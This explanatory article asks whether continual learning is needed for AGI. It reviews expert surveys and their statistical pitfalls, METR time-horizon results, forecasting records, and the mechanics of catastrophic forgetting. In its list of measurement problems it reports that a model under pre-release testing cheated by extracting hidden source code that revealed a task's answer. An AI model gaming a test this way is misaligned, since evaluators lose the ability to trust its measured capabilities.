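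As under AISI's definition, a system with fixed weights could qualify if its notes were good enough. But it would have to match highly capable professionals, many of whom have spent years learning their jobs. If that required months of accumulated documents in its context window, the system might exceed the cost limit. However, it is allowed to fail at up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and those could be the ones that depend most on experience.

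Other forecasts from Wave 8 suggest that the panel sees a large gap between strong performance in software and AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expects a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups put AGI about two decades later. Part of the gap must come from the strict definition and from the time it would take over half the panel to agree. Still, few people would give these dates if they thought the ability to do a full day's programming was most of what AGI required.

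The panel has also considered whether progress might stall. In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast which of three scenarios the average panelist would choose in 2030 to describe the state of AI. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI stays close to its 2025 level, and 23% to rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The experts thought a lasting plateau unlikely, but one that occurred while companies kept adding computing power would be strong evidence against scaling alone. Moderate progress would show much less about whether scaling is enough, because scaling could keep producing gains through 2030 and still never lead to AGI.

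### What the LEAP panel thinks AI lacks

Wave 8 included a question about the factors that will enable or block AGI by 2040. Experts' answers could show how they rank continual learning against computing power, data or new architectures, but the institute's article on the wave does not report the answers. It refers readers to LEAP's website for further questions.

An earlier LEAP question produced a ranking of seven possible limitations of AI. In Wave 2, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was a serious cognitive limitation of the best systems. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median forecasts of its 277 experts and the range covering the middle half of the forecasts.

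| Limitation | Median forecast of the share calling it serious in 2030 | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition, or awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking, came first. The institute discusses this limitation under the heading "Metacognition and Continual Learning" in its analysis of the panelists' written reasons. It says many forecasters regarded the limitation as the core unsolved problem. They complained that models do not detect gaps in their own knowledge, cannot reliably correct themselves and cannot direct their own learning of new skills.

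Long-term memory came last. The table therefore suggests that experts expect continual learning to be largely solved by 2030 if it is considered a kind of memory, but the opposite if it is considered self-directed learning. In their written reasons, panelists who were relaxed about memory pointed to rapid progress in databases that a model can search and in contexts that persist between sessions. Those who were worried asked how an AI could work continuously for years as a human expert does, which is closer to continual learning than to storage. Most panelists seem to have had storage in mind when they gave memory such a low figure.

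The 55% is not the share of experts who thought in 2025 that metacognition was a serious limitation, nor is it the probability that it will be one in 2030. It is a forecast of a future opinion poll. A panelist could have answered 55% while personally thinking the limitation trivial, on the grounds that half of the others would disagree. A limitation can also be serious without preventing AGI, especially under a definition that lets a system fail at some tasks. And because the middle half of the forecasts for metacognition runs from 30% to 70%, its lead over embodiment and generalisation means little. (Members of the public hardly distinguished between the seven, with median forecasts between 25% and 35% for each.)

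According to the institute, the panelists disagreed strongly about whether scaling and better post-training would overcome the limitations. One of the more optimistic wrote that reasoning, memory and embodiment could all improve with "more computing power, more parameters, and more data". Pessimists tended to think that the limitations were linked and that solving them would take entirely new architectures. The institute found few optimists about metacognition and continual learning. One panelist wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]", and called for "serious fundamental advances".

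Panelists made the same kind of argument about mathematics in the same survey wave. Those who thought AI was unlikely to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous open questions, often said that language models could not do it and that new architectures would be necessary. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a reason to give less weight to the bare assertion that an ability needs a new architecture, though it does not refute the argument about continual learning, which concerns a different ability.

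### Interviews with people who expect scaling to work

AISI interviewed experts at length inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with its own Research Unit to identify obstacles to AGI. It published the results on 23 October 2025. AISI favoured experts who expect scaling to work because it wanted to study possible obstacles to reaching AGI in the relatively near future. It warns readers not to treat the results as representing the full range of expert opinion.

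The study identified eight limitations, which AISI summarises under six headings:

- **Tasks that are hard to check.** Models had reached expert level in parts of mathematics and coding, where a program can mark the answer. They lagged on work such as strategic decisions, whose results may take years to appear.
- **Long tasks.** People still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours.
- **Complex environments.** When Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, for example, the business did not make a profit.
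- **Reliability.** Models were sometimes wrong and often sounded confident when they were, and small errors could add up over a long task.
- **Adaptability.** Real jobs require people to absorb a lot of context and to learn as they work.
- **Original insight.** Attempts to have AI write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

Continual learning comes under adaptability, and the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues lists learning after release as one of its eight indicators. AISI sees two ways to improve adaptability. Developers could expand context windows or use them better, or they could find quick and efficient ways to adapt a model's weights to a particular use. Only the second would fit Patel's definition of continual learning as a change of weights.

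Some interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning. AISI adds that current systems arguably have no natural way to learn continually on their own. It suggests watching for progress in techniques such as Self-Adapting Language Models, in which a model alters its own weights in response to new knowledge or examples, and especially for their move from laboratory demonstrations to real use.

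This is arguably the best testimony in any of the surveys that continual learning is necessary, because AISI chose the interviewees largely for their optimism about scaling, and optimists have less reason than skeptics to list missing abilities. But AISI had asked them to name barriers, so even optimists could be expected to name some. Its summary also doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how many of them insisted on continual learning. Those who did may even have been the few who doubted scaling.

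According to AISI, most interviewees agreed that the lack of original insight was a major shortcoming, while fewer said the same about the lack of continual learning. The judgement about original insight was fair in October 2025, but it has held up poorly, at least for mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous open problems in the second half of 2026. That makes original insight one of the first limitations on which AI systems have made major progress. No comparable progress has yet weakened the claim about continual learning.

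### The survey about continual learning

In 2026, a series of articles on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers about the topic and published nine sets of answers. Five of the nine respondents gave their names: two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, a staff member at METR, a researcher at Redwood Research (an organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control) and an undergraduate with a research fellowship there. The series itself calls the survey fairly low-effort. Every question was optional, so only six or seven people answered some of them.

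The survey defined continual learning in the usual three parts: lasting updates during use, efficient learning from them and no catastrophic forgetting. Everyone who rated this definition gave it at least 5 out of 10. But in two comments, respondents objected that it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes down new skills for itself and reads them later. So even this small, specialised group disagreed about whether a system that learns through notes is a continual learner.

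Seven people estimated the chance that continual learners would be in widespread use within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. One respondent gave 40% for widespread use but would have given about 65% for working prototypes whose use was still limited by cost, reliability or security. Another expected widespread use to take 10 to 15 years. A third thought the definition was too loose to support a forecast.

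The other forecast was about transformative AI, which is closer to AGI. The survey defined it as AI that can perform, on its own, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs in the world or earn more than half of all wages. Six people estimated the chance that the first such systems would be continual learners. Four put it above 50%, including three who put it above 70%.

Too few people responded to support a claim about what AI safety researchers in general believe. If the whole field were evenly split on whether the first transformative systems will be continual learners, a random sample of six people would include four or more on the "likely" side about 34% of the time. If the field were evenly split on the three-year forecast, at least five out of seven would fall on the "unlikely" side about 23% of the time. The respondents also weren't a random sample. The highest and lowest answers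 to each forecasting question were 70 percentage points apart, so one can infer almost nothing about what a person expects from their membership in this group.

The survey also did not ask whether continual learning is necessary. A respondent might expect the first transformative systems to be continual learners simply because developers will have built continual learning by then and will include it in everything they sell, even if the systems don't need it. Respondents who gave low answers may think continual learning is essential for AGI under some stricter definition, but not for a system that can do half the world's jobs.

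### The surveys compared

Of the eight surveys and interview studies in the table, only the small 2026 study is known to have included a direct question about continual learning. LEAP's Wave 2 came next closest, as its panelists discussed the subject when explaining their forecasts about metacognition.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Main result | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
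| NLP Community Metasurvey, in Michael | 2022 | NLP researchers | Can scaled-up existing techniques solve practically any important NLP problem? | 17% agreed; respondents expected 47% to | No question |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When will machines outperform people at every task? | 50% chance by 2047 | No question |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 people, probably fewer on AGI | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely | In the panel's text; no published answers from respondents |
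| LEAP Wave 2, from the Forecasting Research Institute | August–September 2025 | 277 experts | What share of the panel will call each limitation serious in 2030? | Metacognition 55%, long-term memory 20% | In panelists' reasons |
| AISI interviews | Published October 2025 | Experts who mostly expect scaling to suffice | What stands between current AI and AGI? | Eight limitations | Some called it essential |
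| LEAP Wave 8, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts and superforecasters | Will most panelists agree that AGI exists before 2100, and when? | 80% chance; if so, median year 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | Possibly, in the question on what will enable or block AGI |
| Continual learning survey | 2026 | 9 AI safety researchers | Will the first transformative AIs be continual learners? | 4 of 6 put it above 50% | Direct questions |
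| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Are current methods enough for AGI? | 52.4% said a breakthrough is needed, 19.4% said current methods are enough | No reported question |

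## How reliable expert opinion is on this question

### How many people answered

AAAI's figure of 76% covers only the people who answered its question about scaling. Even if they had been a random sample of AI researchers, luck could have made the figure a little too high or too low. The usual way to measure this is the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

p is the share who gave the answer, and n is the number of replies. In about 95 out of 100 random samples, the survey's figure falls within this margin of the true one. With 475 replies, the margin for 76% is 3.8 percentage points, so the range is 72% to 80%. With 150 replies, a more likely number because AAAI let respondents choose their topics, the margin is 6.8 points and the range is 69% to 83%. In either case, a clear majority doubts that scaling will produce AGI.

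The people who skipped the question could change the result much more. For example, if only 150 of the 475 answered it, then 114 were doubters (76% of 150), and the result for all 475 depends on what the other 325 think.

| Doubters among the 325 who skipped | Doubters among all 475 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 100% | 92% |

The true share of researchers who doubt scaling is unlikely to be near 24% or 92%, because either figure would require all 325 who skipped the topic to agree on something that divided those who answered. Researchers also tend to choose topics based on what they work on, which is only loosely connected to whether they believe in scaling. For the majority to disappear, those who skipped would have to doubt scaling at half the rate of those who answered. That could happen if the AGI questions mostly attracted people annoyed by hype,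 but it would be a large difference. The bias could also run the other way. Some researchers may have skipped the topic because they find AGI too vague or remote to discuss, and most of them would presumably doubt scaling too.

The 475 respondents volunteered from a larger community, so their answers can't show what the rest of it thinks. A percentage in any survey report is a warning sign if the report omits either the number of people who answered that question or the number who were invited.

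### Academic and corporate researchers

In AAAI's survey, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% were corporate researchers, a mix that could have affected the result. If only half of the corporate researchers doubted scaling, about 82% of everyone else must have doubted it for the total to reach 76%. In that case, a survey split equally between corporate researchers and everyone else would have produced a total of 66%, ten points lower. A breakdown of the answers by employer would show whether the mix made such a difference.

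AI company staff and academics both have a stake in the answer. Company staff often own shares whose value depends on investors believing that more computing power will pay off. Few academics can afford large training runs, so they have more to contribute, and better grounds for funding, if AGI needs new ideas. People who are convinced that scaling will work also have a good reason to join a company that is doing it, so a difference of opinion between the two groups would not prove that either was biased.

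The LEAP panel offers some evidence that experts' employers affect their forecasts less than one might think. The panel's professional groups made similar forecasts in the first three waves, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same for the question about famous mathematical problems discussed below. But a job in industry doesn't by itself give someone access to a leading company's unreleased models.

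That access can matter a great deal. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three models better than any available to the public. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Even a well-informed outsider, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, guessed too low, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

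Outsiders still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. So insiders know more than outsiders, but they don't have a settled answer either.

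Because of this secrecy, an academic who says that today's systems can't learn after release can speak only for the systems that companies have released. METR's published estimate doesn't show whether unreleased systems are capable of continual learning, because it concerns how fast capabilities are growing, not how models acquire them.

### "Tasks" and "occupations"

Forecasts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for machines that can do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later. Taken literally, the second date shouldn't be later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

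The most likely explanation is that respondents pictured different things when they read the two words. "Task" suggests a separate, well-specified piece of work, like the ones researchers already use to test AI, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, such as a surgeon's, with responsibility for patients and years of accumulated experience. If so, some of the 69-year gap may reflect doubts about whether AI can learn on the job, which is part of every occupation but not of any single task. The survey included no questions about learning, so its results can't confirm this.

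Wording can have an even larger effect on very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, cites an earlier survey by the institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. A LEAP author replied that this shows a special difficulty with measuring tiny probabilities, and also thought it debatable whether "every task" and "every occupation" mean the same thing.

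AAAI avoided the problem with tiny numbers by offering verbal answers such as "unlikely". But it asked only one version of the question, so nobody can tell how much the wording mattered. To find out, AAAI could have asked a randomly chosen half of its sample about "current AI approaches" and the other half about "current approaches with the usual yearly improvements". The difference between their answers would have shown how many doubters were objecting only to bigger models.

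### Votes that became probabilities

The forum post mainly criticized LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. LEAP had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The institute reported the average answers, such as 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, as the chances of each scenario, but they are predicted vote shares. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could, with a steady lead, have a 90% chance of winning.

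Two panelists can give the same answer but hold different beliefs. Suppose Ana is certain that opinion will be divided in 2030 and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect rapid progress to get 23% of the votes on average, but Ana gives it no chance of being the panel's main choice, while Ben gives it a 23% chance. If Ben reported the most likely result instead of the average, he would answer 0%.

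The report's author defended the method, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasters even when a question has no objective answer. Still, by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its online announcement.

The corrected figures don't show how likely the experts thought a plateau was. The scenarios also gave panelists who expected AI to stand still no better option than "slow" progress, which included AI that could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. (The report's author replied that some people thought AI had already reached that level.) A low figure for slow progress is therefore poor evidence that experts had ruled out a stall in scaling.

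Readers can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the unit in the headline with the unit in the question. The units match in LEAP's later forecast about AGI. LEAP asked for the probability that most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is a probability, though of panelists' agreement rather than of AGI itself.

### How well experts have predicted test scores

Experts' forecasts of AI test scores are easier to check than their opinions about AGI, and they have often been too low. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that subject experts had underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, also underestimated progress on all three.

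The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a more recent forecast that was too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

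The experts' miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the section had only 15 problems, as a reader commented under the institute's article. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The earlier leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved before. The experts were too cautious, but it's unclear by how much, since with so few problems the margin of error on a score of 33% is about 24 points.

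### METR's time horizon

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80% success. A model with a three-hour horizon usually succeeds at tasks that take a person three hours, though it may need only minutes to do them.

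When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median was 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth experts expected by December had appeared within 18 days.

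By November, the forecasts looked too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the Mythos preview at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, above all three medians. This is higher than METR's May figure for the same model, so METR may have revised its estimate, or Naam may have read the chart loosely. For newer models, Naam compares results from real work with horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability. The comparison implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's systems. This is an extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, those systems have already passed the eight-hour mark that experts expected in 2030.

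These numbers are much less precise than they look, for several reasons:

- **Too few hard tasks.** Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so little was left to show where its ability ended.
- **Estimated human times.** When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest.
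- **Cheating.** METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.
- **Unequal steps.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

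Fithian's result partly excuses the cautious forecasters. Models that crossed the easy stretch would have seemed to be improving faster than they were, and anyone who extended that trend into the range of hours would have relied on an exaggerated rate of improvement. But progress didn't slow down as much as a cautious forecaster might have expected. METR has since added much longer tasks. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

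### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP also asked panelists to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less. In their answers, panelists gave views about what current methods could never do.

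Many of the pessimists thought AI lacked a basic ability. They wrote that the problems called for "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one said that pattern matching would not extend to "the deep creativity required". Another, an expert in the field, thought AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. One panelist cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Optimists expected improved language models to be enough when combined with human work and tools such as the proof checker Lean.

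In September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The optimists had correctly predicted what kind of system would solve it. Many of them had relied on Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified that problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and off by only a few months, although a rival company solved it first. Panelists who dismissed his remark as corporate talk ignored some of the best evidence they had.

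The low number for 2027 was sensible, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't meet that condition before September 2028. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For the only Millennium problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, the prize came more than seven years after publication. With a similar delay, even the 2030 question would resolve as "no", four years after AI produced the proof.

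Scoring the forecasts without considering the reasons for them would therefore be misleading. A panelist who gave 5% for 2030 because of the Clay Institute's rules may have understood AI well, but one who gave 5% because they thought language models could never do such mathematics was wrong about AI.

### Whether these errors matter for continual learning

Defenders of the surveys can reply that people who are bad at predicting test scores may still be good at noticing what the tests leave out. Gary Marcus makes a version of this argument about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He stresses that the chart covers only software tasks, that its best-known version requires only 50% success, and that recent gains may owe more to added tools such as code interpreters than to larger models. The line on the chart could therefore rise steeply while AI systems still lack an important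 ability.

Results from real work support part of this reply. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes inside Google. The index-based estimates are 33 and 41 times these figures. Some gap was predictable, because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, but these gaps are larger than that. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

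The tests overstated what AI could do in an office, but the fast improvement they showed is also appearing in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

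How well the reply works depends on which claim about continual learning it is meant to defend. Released models keep the same weights from one conversation to the next, and bad forecasts don't change that fact. But the claim that more scaling won't give them lasting learning is a prediction about the limits of a method. The pessimists about mathematics made the same kind of prediction and were wrong within a year.

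But mathematics was a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof. So the Navier–Stokes result doesn't answer Patel's objection that developers can't rehearse much real-world work in a simulator.

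## Why current models do not keep learning after release

A released model does not improve with use because running it never changes its weights. Training adjusts the weights by comparing each prediction with a known correct token. When a customer asks a question, the model only makes predictions, and it has no correct answer to compare them with.

A company could resume training a model after release, using its customers' conversations as data. Patel thinks AI companies waste their most valuable data by not training on it. The main technical danger is that this data can cover too few subjects. During pre-training, the model keeps seeing text on every subject, so if learning one subject makes it worse at another, later updates repair the damage. A model that works in a law firm might see only contracts for months. Each update would make it slightly better at contracts but could also make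 it worse at chemistry, with no chemistry text to correct the damage.

### Catastrophic forgetting with one weight

Take the smallest possible network, with a single weight w, and give it two tasks. Its loss on task A is (w − 1)^2, so the best value of w is 1. Its loss on task B is (w + 1)^2, so the best value is −1. Suppose the network has trained on A until w = 1 and now trains on B alone. At each step, the algorithm moves w against the slope of B's loss, which is 2(w + 1). With a step size of 0.1, this happens:

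| Stage | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After 1 step on B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| After 3 steps | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| After 10 steps | −0.79 | 3.19 | 0.05 |
| After many steps | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The loss on A rises from 0 to 4, which is higher than the loss of 1 at w = 0, before the network learned anything. B's loss doesn't measure performance on A, so the algorithm gets no signal that performance on A is getting worse.

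One remedy is a penalty for moving away from the old value. If the network minimises (w + 1)^2 + λ(w − 1)^2 instead, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, w ends up at (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). With λ = 1, w is 0 and both losses are 1. With λ = 9, w is 0.8. The loss on A is only 0.04, but the loss on B is 3.24, so the network has barely learned the new task. Researchers call this trade-off between keeping old learning and acquiring new learning the stability–plasticity dilemma.

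The one-weight example overstates the conflict, because a network with more weights can have room for both tasks. Ordinary training can still make it forget A. Suppose B's loss is (w + v + 1)^2, where v is a second weight that A doesn't use. After training on A, w = 1 and v = 0. Changing v to −2 and leaving w alone would make both losses 0. But the slope of B's loss is the same for both weights, so training on B moves them equally, to w = 0 and v = −1, and the loss on A rises to 1.

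### Protecting old weights and replaying old data

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) deals with the two-weight case by protecting each weight according to how much the old task depends on it. It comes from a 2017 paper by DeepMind, as IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* recounts. The network trains on B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)^2

θ stands for all the weights, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after training on A. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's predictions on A change when weight i changes a little. In the example, F is zero for v and positive for w, so v moves to −2, w stays at 1, and the network learns B without forgetting A. But when both tasks need the same weight, EWC faces the same compromise as before. Inductive Bias notes that penalties of this kind tend to fail when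 new categories keep arriving and the network must tell all of them apart without knowing which task it is doing.

Replay is simpler. The developer mixes some old data into the new, so that training continues to reduce the loss on A. With two weights, even a small share of A's examples eventually leads training to w = 1 and v = −2, since no other solution satisfies both tasks. According to Inductive Bias, developers can also update a large language model on new text by replaying a small fraction of the old text and raising the step size, then lowering it again. Researchers have found that this works as well as retraining on all the data, in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

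That recipe suits a developer with a big batch of new text and access to the old text better than it suits a model learning from a stream of experience. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object that a model has to replay more and more data as its experience grows. Modern models also go through many rounds of training, so the developer has to decide how much data from each round to replay.

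### Forgetting in a real language model

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested forgetting by training a model with 4 billion parameters on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on all 20, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 when the training had just repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

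Whether the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. In a second experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. The model had also not entirely lost the facts it forgot. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the original statement. Many of its wrong answers contained a later fact instead.

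The model also got worse at answering unrelated questions. After 20 rounds of training with varied examples, its score on 100 of them, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A company could hardly accept that loss in exchange for 20 sentences of new information. The test was harsh, because most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues note that varied examples changed the weights less than repetition did, which may explain part of their advantage.

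### Loss of plasticity

Forgetting happens when new learning damages old learning. A network that has trained for a long time can also become slow to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common kind of unit that outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every example, the unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its weights make no difference. The slope that training uses to adjust those weights is then zero, so later training on similar examples can't revive the unit. As more units stop responding this way, the network has fewer that can still learn.

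Standard techniques reduce the problem. For example, layer normalisation keeps signals within a normal range, and weight decay shrinks weights slightly at each step. Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem by switching abruptly between tasks, since the real world usually changes more gradually.

### Which old problems remain in large models

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues that scale and pre-training have made both forgetting and loss of plasticity much milder. His best evidence is that developers already train language models in successive stages on very different data, which would fail if each stage wiped out the last. He also cites findings that pre-trained models forget less than ones trained from scratch, and that wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because different tasks change different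 weights.

This shows that forgetting is manageable when a developer chooses the data, tests the result and can go back to an earlier version if a stage goes wrong. It is weaker evidence about learning from whatever a customer is doing. The evidence on whether larger models forget less is also mixed, since Transformer mentions signs that larger language models may forget more. In October 2025, 23 researchers discussed the question at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Their report (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*) calls for systematic studies of when scale is enough to limit forgetting and when developers still need special methods.

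Researchers also disagree about how much a network forgets internally. Lampinen cites studies in which a network kept most of its internal knowledge of an old task and mainly lost the link to its output, so retraining the last layers restored the skill. At Dagstuhl, Gido van de Ven of the University of Groningen argued that the internal loss looks small in absolute terms but, relative to what the network had learned from the task, tends to be just as catastrophic as the loss at the output.

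### Problems that matter more now

Even a model that forgot nothing might learn too slowly to be useful. Lampinen thinks current models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another quickly, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than one might expect from that training. Patel, setting out the optimists' case, grants that models are, very roughly, a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training. This gap matters more after release, because pre-training can make up for it with trillions of tokens, while a month in a new job supplies only a month's worth of examples.

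A system that learns on its own must also judge whether it has succeeded. In training, developers supply the answers or a program that checks them, but most work comes with neither. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable reason to change anything. A user who writes "too long" may want the model to shorten every answer, only its emails, or only that one answer. Nobody has yet shown a system that can collect its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that a system with human-level learning would have to do both.

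The third difficulty is deciding what to keep. A model should not save everything, partly because some knowledge stops being true. Martin Mundt of the University of Bremen told the Dagstuhl seminar about training language models on books spanning 250 years. Language and society changed so much over that period that some of what a model had learned became obsolete. Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester went further and called minimising forgetting the wrong goal. He would rather measure how much skill a system retains, and how much that helps it with new tasks, for each unit of computing power.

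Lampinen doesn't claim that AI has to solve all these problems to be useful. He writes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but that the model can still produce new insights in it.

### Why companies hold back

Even if models could learn without forgetting, continual learning would still be hard to sell, first because of its cost. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, at one byte per weight, so private copies for a million users would take up about a million terabytes. Developers can avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Transformer compares the size of one add-on to a short phone video, though it says add-ons work for small updates but not for large changes in skill. Training for each user would also cost money, and Lampinen lists the expense of frequent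 or personal updates among the main practical obstacles.

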